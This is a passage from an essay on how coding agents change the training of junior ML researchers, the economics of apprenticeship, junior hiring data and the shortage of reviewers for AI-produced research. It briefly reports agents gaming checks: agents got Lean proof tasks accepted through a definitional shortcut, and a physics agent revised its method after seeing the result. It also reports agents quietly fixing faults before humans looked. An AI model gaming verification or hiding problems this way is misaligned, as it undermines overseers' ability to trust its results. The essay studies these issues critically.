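| Designing controls | Changing one thing at a time to isolate a bug | Ruling out other explanations when the code works |
| Noticing odd results | Recognising an error | Recognising a wrong result when no error appears |
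| Distrusting a number | Tracing a value back through the code | Knowing whether the data and the measure support the claim |

Choosing questions is probably the part of research judgment that depends least on coding skill. Building many experiments teaches a researcher what is feasible, but much of what else they need is knowledge about a field and its people. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of knowing which angles people in a subfield consider tired. Social scientists learn this over years of conference conversations and rejected papers.

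Feedback on this skill is also slow. Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* that a particle-physics analysis can take up most of a graduate student's time. A student may therefore see how only one or two choices of question turn out. ML projects are usually shorter, but juniors can still wait months to learn whether a question was worth asking. If agents shorten that wait, juniors could learn this skill sooner.

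Junior researchers would still have to make the choices themselves. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 leading models 50 papers on AI for materials research and asked for new hypotheses. Hypotheses from different companies' models were almost as similar to each other as repeated answers from one model (0.64 against 0.72, where 1 is the maximum). Asking ten models instead of one raised the effective number of distinct hypotheses only from 2.9 to 3.6. A junior researcher who picks from an AI's list therefore chooses from a narrow range.

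A control is a comparison that would come out differently if the favoured explanation were wrong. One example is tuning a baseline as carefully as the new method. People can think of controls without writing code, and a mentor can teach them how using published papers. Debugging is also useful practice because it trains people to change one thing at a time. In the web-game experiment, agent users predicted the effects of code changes as well as chatbot users did, which is weak evidence that people can still reason this way when they delegate coding. With agents running the experiments, a junior could propose several controls and see all the results in the time it used to take to code one.

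Noticing odd results depends more on experience. Bisht and colleagues note that people with long laboratory experience can often tell that data are suspiciously tidy, or that a plot looks wrong, even when they can't fully explain how. That experience comes from seeing results rather than writing code, so a junior who studies the training curves from a hundred agent-run experiments might develop this sense faster than one who codes ten. But an agent may repair a fault before anyone looks, as it could with the leaked test data, leaving the junior to see only normal results.

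Knowing when to distrust a number is the research skill closest to what the programming experiments tested. In one of Moreno and colleagues' analyses, an AI agent wrote a faulty test of how well its model fitted the data. The test made every fit look nearly perfect, with p-values of about 0.99. Even a correct model shouldn't fit noisy data that well every time, so someone who understood p-values would suspect the test. To find out what was wrong, they would have to read the code. The agent eventually replaced the test on its own. In the Trio experiment, the AI group fell furthest behind on debugging questions, so knowing when to distrust a number seems to be the research skill that delegating code is most likely to weaken.

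### What Anthropic's staff reported

The closest direct evidence about people who do ML research comes from Anthropic (2025), which surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they used Claude in 59% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Debugging was the most common daily use, reported by 55%.

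Some interviewees thought they were losing skills or missing chances to learn. One explained that people who debug a hard problem by hand read a lot of code that doesn't help solve it, but learn how the system works from that reading. With Claude, they skip it and go straight to the problem. Another interviewee used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details in conversation, but now has to ask the AI.

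Others weren't worried. One said testing ideas faster had helped them learn, and another accepted that their engineering skills were fading but thought they could get them back if necessary. Many had also taken on work outside their specialism. Staff may therefore have gained breadth while losing depth, but the survey can't show whether either happened because Anthropic didn't test their skills.

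Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by relying on it. A security engineer said Claude once proposed a solution that was clever in a dangerous way, like something a very talented junior might propose, and that only someone with experience would have seen the problem. A senior engineer mostly used Claude when they already knew what the answer should look like, an ability they had developed by programming without AI. They said that if they were earlier in their career, they would need deliberate effort to keep improving.

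Staff also asked each other fewer questions, though about half reported no change in how their teams collaborated. One employee sent 80 to 90% of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that juniors came to them less often, but said that juniors now got better answers and learned faster. This is probably a good trade for questions about how a codebase works. It may be a worse one for research judgment, because a colleague asked about a failed run might also say that the experiment wasn't worth running.

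All of this evidence is self-reported by staff at one company, about its own product. About half of the responses came from people who answered a post in internal chat channels, and the interviewees were the first 53 to reply, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. The answers weren't anonymous, which may have made staff more positive about Claude. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* included questions about years of experience and whether each person's role was mainly research or engineering, but the published results don't break the answers down by either. The worries about juniors come largely from senior staff, and the results don't show how common they were among researchers.

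### Evidence since the survey

More recent data from AI companies describe how people use agents, not what they can do without them. OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Expertise therefore still seems useful when an agent writes the code, but the session records don't show how people acquired it.

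Researchers outside the companies have asked how scientists check AI-written code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) draws on a 2025 survey of 868 scientists who program. Those who used AI described a recent example from their own work. Their answers can show how people check code, but not whether they are getting better or worse at it.

The closest randomized evidence comes from coursework. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 30 undergraduate and 25 graduate classes in subjects that include machine learning. The researchers randomized whole courses, and instructors chose their measures of learning before they knew their course's assignment. The positive result is encouraging for ML teaching, but the instructors designed the AI tools to help students learn, while a junior researcher uses an agent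 to finish a project.

No randomized trial appears to have tested how agents affect the research judgment of ML students, fellows or lab staff, so the debate about research training rests mostly on argument.

### The case for handing over implementation

Moreno and colleagues argue that physics students should hand much of their coding to AI agents. Their system gives Claude Code a short prompt, archived collision data and access to published papers. The agents select the data, estimate uncertainties and write a report, while other agents review each stage. A person steps in only once, to approve the method before the agents look at the real result. An analysis takes about ten hours on a subscription costing roughly $200 a month. The researchers compared nine measurements with published values. Eight agreed to within two standard deviations, though in some cases this was partly because the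 agents' uncertainties were large.

Moreno and colleagues, who are physicists, say that students spend much of their training writing code that closely resembles code from dozens of other analyses, and that they learn little from it after a short period. If agents wrote that code, students could spend more time developing physical intuition, asking good questions and judging whether results are trustworthy. The physicists still want students to learn to program, understand their analysis code and check anything an agent contributes, but they don't expect students to write every line.

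This argument may apply even better to ML, where agents can run many experiments without waiting for laboratory equipment. A junior who spends four days coding an experiment and one day interpreting it could hand over the coding and have time to interpret several experiments a week. The programmer Kent Beck (quoted in Willison, 2025) similarly says that AI can let junior software engineers replace three hours of searching for the right programming interface with twenty minutes of comparing options, and that the time saved goes into learning. The Middlebury experiment gives this some support, since students with AI spent less time writing, spent more time reading, and learned more.

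Juniors might not spend the time this way, because a supervisor could give them more projects instead. Moreno and colleagues show that agents can do the work, but they don't test whether students learn more when agents do it. They also point out that faculty contribute mainly through judgment rather than by writing code. But most faculty developed that judgment during years of doing the implementation themselves, so their example doesn't show that a student can skip those years.

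### The case that expertise comes from doing the work

In a short appendix that they describe as speculative, Bisht and colleagues write that scientific papers rarely record which procedures fail in practice, which measurements are misleading, or which ideas several groups have quietly abandoned. AI models trained on papers therefore lack this knowledge, which people acquire by doing research. Bisht and colleagues argue that if scientists handed all their research tasks to AI, the world would eventually stop producing human experts, and nobody would have the background to evaluate an AI's unexpected result.

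Other researchers explain why doing the work might matter. DeBardeleben argues that some scientific judgment, such as deciding whether an instrument is behaving normally, can't be cleanly separated from carrying out an experiment. Similarly, an ML researcher watching a training run has to decide whether a sudden jump in the error is harmless. Castellacci and colleagues argue that doctoral students absorb a discipline's unwritten knowledge by debugging without help.

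Zhang goes further and claims that people can't reliably verify work they had no part in producing. This is too strong, since supervisors regularly find mistakes in analyses their students ran. Zhang also makes a narrower, more plausible claim that someone who has never coded interview transcripts by hand will struggle to tell whether an AI has coded them well. Yet Zhang recommends delegating the running of analyses, because people can specify most of the steps in advance. Both the narrower claim and this advice can be right if the person delegating is already skilled, but a junior researcher may still learn from tasks that are routine for a senior one.

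In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) say that experienced researchers have rarely taught judgment directly, and that people picked it up through years of apprenticeship. They say they know of no tested way to reach the same level without those years. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the years of implementation were necessary. Until recently, someone had to write the code to get experimental results, so almost every expert has written a lot of it. We therefore can't tell from their careers which part of the experience produced their judgment.

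The argument from unwritten expertise may also be weaker for ML than for laboratory science, which Bisht and colleagues mainly discuss. An ML project can save its code, data and the logs of every failed run, so much more of the experience is available to someone who wasn't there. Bisht and colleagues cite a study in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make new chemical compounds, and the model's suggestions worked better than those of experienced chemists. Records of failure can therefore contain some of the knowledge that papers omit, although a junior may not learn from them as well as that model did.

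### Can juniors learn judgment without doing the implementation?

Both sides want juniors to understand their code and question results. They disagree about whether juniors can learn judgment just by planning and reviewing experiments that an agent runs, or must also run experiments themselves.

In one of the physics analyses, agents measured the strength of a Higgs boson signal, which the standard theory predicts should be 1. When they first looked at the real result, they got 0.34. An agent traced this to an arbitrary assumption about the size of the main background, replaced the assumption with a measurement, and got 1.20. The correction may well be right, but physicists normally settle their method before they see the result so that they can't steer it towards the expected answer. Both values had uncertainties above 1.1, so even the first result didn't conflict with the theory.

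A student reviewing this analysis has to decide whether the correction would have been justified if it had moved the result away from 1. Moreno and colleagues could reasonably argue that students would learn to ask this by discussing twenty such cases, which agents can now produce quickly. Their critics could answer that a student who has never estimated a background wouldn't know which assumptions to question.

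In *Read Less, Steer More* (2026), the programmer Edward Yang describes a similar problem among juniors he was coaching. They found that they had to read much more code when working with coding agents than they had before, and asked how to get better at it. Yang replied that moving from writing code to reviewing it was hard even before AI. He advised them to treat the agent as a very fast typist, tell it exactly how they wanted the code to look, and make it justify anything that didn't make sense. People find code easier to read when they have been closely involved in producing it.

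This partly supports Moreno and colleagues, because juniors can direct the work closely without typing the code. But juniors have to know what good code looks like before they can insist on it. Yang also tells beginners to read every edit for a while, and to type code themselves, at least at first, if that is how they work out where it should go. He thinks writing and running code teaches people things they couldn't easily work out by thinking. His account suggests that juniors need some hands-on work early on, but it is one person's experience, and he doesn't report how the juniors did afterwards.

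How much a junior needs to build experiments probably depends on the skill. They can practise designing controls on paper, but it's harder to see how someone who has never built an experiment would learn to find a subtle fault in one.

### A trial with junior ML researchers

To test this, researchers could randomly assign first-year doctoral students and research fellows to one of three ways of working for six months. All would work the same number of hours and get the same amount of mentoring. Before each experiment, they would write down what they expected to happen and what would change their minds.

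1. The hands-on group would write and debug its own experiment code, using AI only to answer conceptual questions.
2. The agent group would have agents write and run the code, and would use the time saved to plan and interpret more experiments.
3. The matched group would also use agents, but would run only as many experiments as the hands-on group and spend longer studying each one.

If the agent group did better than the matched group, the likely reason would be that it saw more experiments. Comparing the matched group with the hands-on group would show whether writing the code teaches something that extra study doesn't.

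Afterwards, everyone would review 20 unfamiliar ML results without AI. Ten would contain a fault, such as leaked test data or a poorly tuned baseline, and participants would have access to the code and logs. Counting only the faults they found would reward people who distrust everything, so a better score is:

score = share of faulty results flagged − share of sound results flagged

A junior who flags nine of the faulty results and six of the sound ones scores 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. A junior who flags seven of the faulty results and one of the sound ones scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and would be more useful to a research group.

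Participants would also design controls for a new claim and rank proposals for projects that a laboratory had already completed but not published. Experts would grade the controls without knowing which group each participant was in. The rankings would be a cruder measure, since a project can fail even when the question was good. A second round of reviews, with agents available, would show which group was best at supervising AI.

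The hands-on group might use agents anyway, as people in the Trio pilots did. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends defining compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. The experimenters could check compliance using logs from computers they provide, but they should still analyse everyone in the group they were originally assigned to, because people who break the rules may differ from those who follow them.

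By the same calculation as before, detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations between two groups would take about 64 people in each. Showing that agents do little harm would take more people. If two groups were truly equal, the trial would need about 178 people in each to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 0.3 standard deviations. A trial with three groups would therefore need more than 500 junior researchers, from many universities and fellowship programmes.

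## Why research groups may stop paying to train juniors

Juniors can learn research judgment from experienced people only if a research group takes them on. Training juniors takes money and senior researchers' time, and the juniors may leave for a competitor afterwards. Groups have accepted this partly because juniors did useful routine work while they learned. If AI does that work more cheaply, training them is harder to justify.

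### How juniors have paid for their training

The economist Gary Becker argued that firms have little reason to teach general skills, which are just as useful at other firms. A rival can hire the trained employee for a higher salary without having paid for the training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains how employers have got around this. A law firm, for example, can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. The associate accepts lower pay in return for learning the job, so the firm recovers the cost of training before the associate can leave.

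ML research has had a looser version of this bargain. A doctoral student who runs baselines and keeps the group's code working saves senior researchers time, and gets advice and co-authored papers in return. Suppose a student takes three hours of a supervisor's week but does routine work that would have taken the supervisor ten. The supervisor saves seven hours. If an agent can do the same work after half an hour of instructions, the supervisor loses two and a half hours a week by relying on the student instead, unless the student can do something the agent can't.

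AI also makes experts more productive by letting each one direct far more work. Garicano quotes an Anthropic cofounder who considers pay packages of around $100 million over four years cheap for top AI researchers. So a trained expert may be worth more than ever, while the work that used to pay for the training disappears.

### Garicano and Rayo's model

In *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), Garicano and Rayo use a model of one senior and one junior to work out when seniors will still train juniors in exchange for work. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), the junior can't afford to pay for training and can't make a binding promise to pay later, so the senior accepts work instead. If the senior taught everything at once, the junior could leave and earn an expert's income elsewhere. The senior therefore teaches gradually, and the junior stays to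 learn the rest. The junior gains expertise they couldn't have bought, and the senior profits because the junior's work is worth more than the junior's pay.

AI changes this bargain in two ways. It raises the minimum a junior has to know to produce anything AI can't produce alone. Juniors then have to start at a higher level and finish sooner, so the senior gets fewer years of work from them. AI also lets a fully trained person produce more, which makes the training more valuable and gives the junior more reason to stay and work for it.

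Garicano and Rayo compare the ceiling with the floor using what they call the expertise leverage ratio:

ratio = output of a fully trained graduate ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

This definition comes from what appears to be the later version of Garicano and Rayo's paper, which is about careers in general. In the version about apprenticeships, they instead divide by what AI produces on its own. The two ratios should usually be close, since a novice who can only just outperform AI produces about as much as AI does.

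Their main result is that if the ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below e there is no such guarantee, and further advances in AI could end training.

### Where e comes from

A simplified version of the model shows why the threshold is e. Suppose the junior earns nothing during training, output depends only on knowledge, and both people discount future income at a rate of r per year. Call the junior's yearly output x(t) at time t and x(T) at the end of training. A junior who leaves early keeps earning x(t) from then on, while one who stays earns x(T) from time T. The junior stays as long as:

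x(t) ≤ x(T) × e^(−r(T − t))

The senior wants as much output as possible without giving the junior a reason to leave, so teaches just fast enough to keep the two sides equal. Adding up the junior's discounted output over the training period gives:

senior's gain = x(T) × T × e^(−rT)

Longer training gives the senior more years of work, but the junior has to start at a lower level. The senior gains most when T = 1/r. The junior's starting output is then x(T) ÷ e, so a graduate produces e times as much as a beginner. This arrangement can continue unchanged unless AI can match that beginner, in which case the junior has to start at a higher level and the training is shorter than the senior would like.

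Suppose a graduate produces 10 units a year, and a novice has to produce 2 to beat AI. The ratio is 5, well above e. AI then improves, and the figures become 12 and 5, so the ratio falls to 2.4. With a discount rate of 20% a year, the simplified model gives these results:

| | Graduate's output | Output needed to beat AI | Ratio | Length of training | Senior's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI | 10 | 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 years | 18.4 |
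| Better AI | 12 | 5 | 2.4 | 4.4 years | 21.9 |
| Better still | 12 | 9 | 1.3 | 1.4 years | 12.9 |

In the second row the ratio is below e, but the senior gains more than before because graduates have become more productive. With graduates producing 12, the senior's gain drops below its original level only once a novice has to produce about 7.2 to beat AI, a ratio of about 1.7. Training can therefore still be profitable when the ratio is below e, but it could stop being profitable if AI keeps raising the output a novice has to beat faster than it raises the output of graduates. A group that also has to pay for recruitment or equipment would stop training juniors sooner than this example suggests.

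### PhDs, fellowships and company laboratories

The result assumes that the junior can neither pay for training nor commit to staying, that the senior can withhold knowledge, and that the senior bases their decisions on what they gain from the junior's work. These assumptions fit some kinds of ML training better than others.

Company laboratories probably fit the model most closely, since their researchers can leave and competitors want to hire them. But junior researchers at AI companies can earn good salaries from the start, whereas the junior in the model works for little or nothing. To make a profit, the company needs the junior's work to be worth more than the salary, which is harder to achieve if an agent can do most of that work. Shares that employees would lose by leaving early also give them a reason to stay, so the company has less need to ration what it teaches.

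Doctoral students have a different reason to stay, because they want the degree. Universities and public funders also pay for some places because they want to train people, so a supervisor may not need to recover the full cost. The model fits better when the supervisor pays a student from a research grant and could spend the money on something else. Gusev and Bernal Neira raise the choice between paying researchers and buying computing time as an open question for research institutions. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of AI computation a day, or about $150,000 over 250 working days, which is probably more than a doctoral student costs most universities in a year.

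Fellowships fit the model least well. An outside funder that wants to bring people into the field may pay the fellow, and the mentor mainly gives time. Fellowships often last only a few months, so the fellow has little time to do useful work in return. Mentors may take part because they want to help or are looking for future colleagues, and AI doesn't remove either reason.

In all three settings, seniors control less of the knowledge than they do in the model. Juniors can read published papers and code, and can ask an AI to explain them. Seniors therefore have less to offer in exchange for routine work, but juniors also lose less if a group stops training them. They would still lose the tacit knowledge that papers leave out.

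### Ide's model of who juniors learn from

Juniors could lose some of this tacit knowledge even if they all keep their jobs. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models a whole economy instead of a single pair. In the model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert.

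Each expert needs a fixed set of routine tasks done. Machines do the tasks they can, and novices do the rest. More novices want to work for the best experts than those experts have room for. The novices would pay for a place, but they have no savings and can't borrow against their future skill, so they can't accept a wage below zero. When machines can do more of the tasks, the best experts therefore hire fewer novices, even if the training those novices would have received was worth more than the money the experts save. The displaced novices find places with less skilled experts, learn less from them, and later have less skill to pass on.

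In the long run, the economy's growth depends on how many novices learn from each active expert:

growth factor per period = (novices per expert)^θ

θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of everyone else. In Ide's numerical example, θ is 0.5 and automation reduces the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. The growth factor per period falls from √1.7 to √1.2, or from about 1.30 to 1.10. Ide's discounting implies that a period is about ten years, so annual growth falls from roughly 2.7% to 0.9%.

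Output initially jumps by 68%, partly because the machines in this example are twice as productive as novices. But growth is then slower, which lowers output by 16% each period relative to what it would have been without the automation. After three periods, or about 30 years, output is slightly lower than it would have been. Ide chose these values to illustrate the model, so they aren't a forecast of AI's effect on growth.

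Ide also describes when automation would help. If AI saves experts enough supervision time, they can run more projects and take on more novices in total. A senior ML researcher whose agents run ten experiments at once might have room for more juniors. But this doesn't work if supervision time per junior is the bottleneck, or if the machines are only slightly better than the novices they replace. Automating tasks that involve no contact with an expert doesn't harm learning either. Sorting out incompatible software versions is probably one such task, unlike the weekly discussion of odd results.

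Some evidence suggests that where people start their careers matters, though none of it concerns AI. Ide cites research by Oyer on economists who entered weak academic job markets. They started at lower-ranked institutions, which had lasting effects on their research productivity. In another study Ide cites, younger engineers at a large company got more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. There is little systematic evidence on whether AI is moving juniors away from the best mentors, but anecdotal reports suggest that some graduates are taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

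### What payroll records show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most widely cited evidence on junior hiring. It uses records from ADP, a US payroll company, for a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. It ranks occupations by how easily language models could do their tasks and divides them into five groups.

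From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The researchers express the gap as a shortfall compared with equal growth:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if those occupations had kept pace. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%.

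The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations did not start leaving or losing their jobs at a higher rate. We would expect this pattern if firms still wanted the people they had trained but were less willing to train new ones. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks outright. Employment is flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

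Young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. This may be partly because more exposed occupations also employ more graduates. After adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap shrinks to 9 points, and the 95% interval includes zero. This adjustment is hard to interpret because something other than AI may have affected graduate jobs, or AI may affect them precisely because they involve the kind of knowledge people learn from books.

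Some of the differences between occupations also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their results differ from the surveys mostly in education, health care and public administration. They describe their findings as patterns in the data and do not claim that AI caused them.

### Firms that adopted AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. The May 2026 revision covers about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms, up from nearly 62 million workers in an early version. The data combine LinkedIn résumés with job advertisements from 2015 to 2025.

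The study counts a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up only 3.7% of the firms but about 16% of the jobs. Junior employment followed similar trends at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters compared with other firms, and the gap reached about 9% after six quarters. Here too, the main cause was slower hiring. Senior employment at adopters showed no such break.

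This comparison is useful because it covers what firms did as well as which jobs AI might affect. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and larger ones adopt it more often. A firm planning to reorganise might both advertise for an AI specialist and stop hiring juniors, even if AI wasn't yet doing much junior work. Many firms also count as non-adopters even though their employees use AI informally, which probably makes the measured difference too small.

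The timing is a little surprising, since the decline began in early 2023, when models were much weaker than they are now. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have cut hiring because they expected AI to take over the work soon. A research group could take fewer students for the same reason. Training a doctoral student takes years, so a supervisor deciding whether to offer a place has to guess what agents will be able to do by the end of the degree.

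### Interest rates and contrary findings

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) argues that interest rates explain the payroll pattern better than AI does. Axios summarises the case in *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). The US central bank raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, and new workers usually suffer most when the job market weakens. ChatGPT came out in the middle of this period, so timing alone can't separate the two causes.

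Interest rates probably explain some of the general slowdown in hiring, but they fit the later data less well. The gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates also leaves the 18-point difference almost unchanged. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that junior employment at adopting firms responds differently to unexpected changes in interest rates.

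A general hiring slowdown could also produce a gap because more exposed jobs often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. If all firms hire less, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds falls faster in those jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this and found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

Other researchers have found little or no effect. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* describes work by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who compared unemployment among workers more and less exposed to AI. They found no detectable difference on three of their five measures of exposure, and a difference of only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points on the other two. Ide mentions a study by Johnston and Makridis that found employment and wage gains for younger workers, and Danish research that found little effect on earnings. In September 2026, TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse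 hasn't hit recent college grads* reported another result that conflicts with the payroll study.

Some of these results are compatible with a fall in junior hiring. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which doesn't raise unemployment but does end their training. There is good evidence that firms have been hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations than in others, but only moderate evidence that AI is the main reason.

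It is also unclear how far the result extends to ML research, because neither study reports separate results for ML researchers. Most doctoral students and fellows probably fall outside the payroll data, which cover only full-time employees, and many people who finish a PhD are over 25. Demand for ML researchers may also have grown enough to offset any loss of routine work. Researchers could measure the change directly by counting new doctoral places, fellowships and first research jobs in ML for each year since 2022 and comparing them with the number of applicants. Based on Ide's model, they could also record who supervises the juniors, because the number of places could stay the same while the best groups take fewer people.

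### Kent Beck's case for hiring juniors

Beck argues that AI makes juniors a better investment. In an essay excerpted in Conffab's *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better*, he describes the standard view that juniors at first cost more than they produce, because they ask questions, break things and need code review. If AI shortens this stage, the employer starts to profit sooner.

Suppose a junior costs a group $5,000 a month more than they contribute for the first 18 months, then contributes $5,000 a month more than they cost. If the junior leaves after three years, the group breaks even. If AI halves the first stage to nine months, the group loses $45,000 and then gains $135,000, for a profit of $90,000.

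Beck's argument seems to contradict Garicano and Rayo's model, in which shorter training can leave the senior worse off. In their model, the senior profits only while the junior is learning, because a trained junior can earn their full value elsewhere. Beck's argument works if juniors stay after they become useful and contribute more than they cost. A doctoral student who becomes productive in the first year instead of the third will usually stay for several more years. But a company's junior researcher might leave for a competitor, or get a raise that uses up most of the profit.

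Beck's argument also depends on how juniors use AI. In the passage Willison quotes, Beck describes juniors who use it to learn faster while maintaining the quality of their code, and who don't just accept whatever it produces. He reports what he has seen rather than measurements. Many people in the Trio experiment instead handed the work to AI, and a manager who pushes juniors to finish as many tasks as possible may encourage them to do the same.

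Beck's argument is weaker now that agents can do whole tasks. Beck compares a junior who has AI with one who doesn't, but a research group can also compare the junior with an agent that needs no training. If agents have already passed last year's standard, a junior who reaches it in half the time must also become useful at something agents still do badly, such as judging whether a result is worth believing. A group that expects to need people with that skill in five years has a reason to train juniors now, but it would save money if a competitor trained them instead.

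## Where reviewers of AI-produced research will come from

If every research group leaves training to its competitors, ML may run short of expert reviewers, people who can judge whether a research result is correct and what it shows. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described a similar problem in automated industrial plants. Computers handled normal operation, while human operators watched for faults and took over when one occurred. Many of those operators had once run the plant by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on their skills", which nobody could expect later generations of operators to have.

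She reasoned that people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing whether their actions worked. They understand and remember little from classroom teaching without practice, and they recall knowledge less easily if they seldom use it. Yet operators have to take over when something unusual is happening, so they need more skill than usual. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too late. An agent that repairs a faulty data split before anyone sees the 99% score similarly hides a problem, although the resulting score is correct.

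Plant operators may have minutes or seconds to act, while a reviewer of ML research can spend days on a result, so Bainbridge's points about reaction times and manual control matter little here. Her point about knowledge probably applies, because the senior ML researchers who supervise agents today learned by running experiments themselves, and their successors may not have. Bainbridge was raising a concern rather than reporting a measurement. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, looked at case studies in three domains and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the problems she described remained.

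### Safety plans that depend on reviewers

A shortage of reviewers could be especially serious in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) describes using AI to speed up safety research as AI companies' main alignment strategy. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic had Claude search the literature, propose methods and train models to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure. Claude improved the benchmark scores for all ten without making the models less capable. The full paper reports that Claude's best method for reducing deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

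People still have to decide whether a better score means a safer model. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and its benchmarks measure common failures instead. frmsaul expects people to keep choosing the metrics, working out what could go wrong and interpreting surprising results. *Alignment is not solved* says research taste may be a bottleneck because nobody knows how to evaluate it reliably. Junior researchers have learned these kinds of judgment through apprenticeship.

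How much this matters depends on the type of work. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the work into running experiments, conceptual research on what alignment should aim for and how to measure it, and directly making particular systems more aligned. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) is most optimistic about automating work that people can evaluate through experiments or formal proofs, and hopes that this work will then help automate the conceptual part. Expert reviewers would be hardest to replace in conceptual research, where there may be no benchmark.

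### Agents already produce more than people can check

Gusev and Bernal Neira, who work on optimization at Purdue University, fell behind on reviewing their own agents' output within weeks. They gave groups of coding agents a topic or a whole field, a collection of papers and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. The agents ran on one machine, using four subscriptions that together cost $800 a month. By 25 September 2026, the agents had produced material for 45 papers in optimization and physical science, including 22 complete drafts, and had proposed eight programmes of catalysis experiments. The drafts and proposals came to about 1,700 pages.

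To estimate the work of reviewing all this, Gusev and Bernal Neira assumed three working days per item:

(45 + 8) × 3 = 159 working days

That is more than seven months for one person. If the agents took four weeks, or 20 working days, keeping pace with them would take about eight full-time reviewers. The three days are an assumption, and the two researchers think a careful check of a long draft would take longer. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. The work looks good enough to be worth checking, so they can't simply ignore the backlog.

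Other scientists also spend time checking AI's work. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists. Among those who said AI saves them time, 46% use over a quarter of the saved time to check what it produces, and 89% use over a tenth, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The survey report, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), gives the average saving as nearly seven hours a week, a quarter of which is about an hour and three quarters. More than half of these scientists keep at least three quarters of the time they save.

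The survey shows that checking AI output takes effort, but it is weaker evidence of a shortage of expert reviewers. The scientists answered questions about checking output for themselves, which is different from independent review. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, but later stages include laboratory experiments and data collection. The participants came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

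Records of ChatGPT use suggest that checking takes expertise as well as time. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that the scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, for example to have it checked or revised. They followed up more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. The messages don't show what the scientists checked outside ChatGPT. In alignment research, the Alignment Journal pays its reviewers and adds a bonus for early reviews, a small sign that reviewers' time is already scarce.

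### Why proof checkers help mathematics more than ML

Mathematicians can hand much of the checking to a proof assistant such as Lean. A person or an AI writes the proof as code, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. They can also have Lean list every unproved assumption the proof relies on.

A person or an agent still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. In one 2026 project that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, agents got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted by exploiting a shortcut in a definition. In another, Lean accepted a statement that was true only because the class of functions it covered contained only the zero function. Human reviewers noticed the problem. But the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so the reviewer has much less to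 read.

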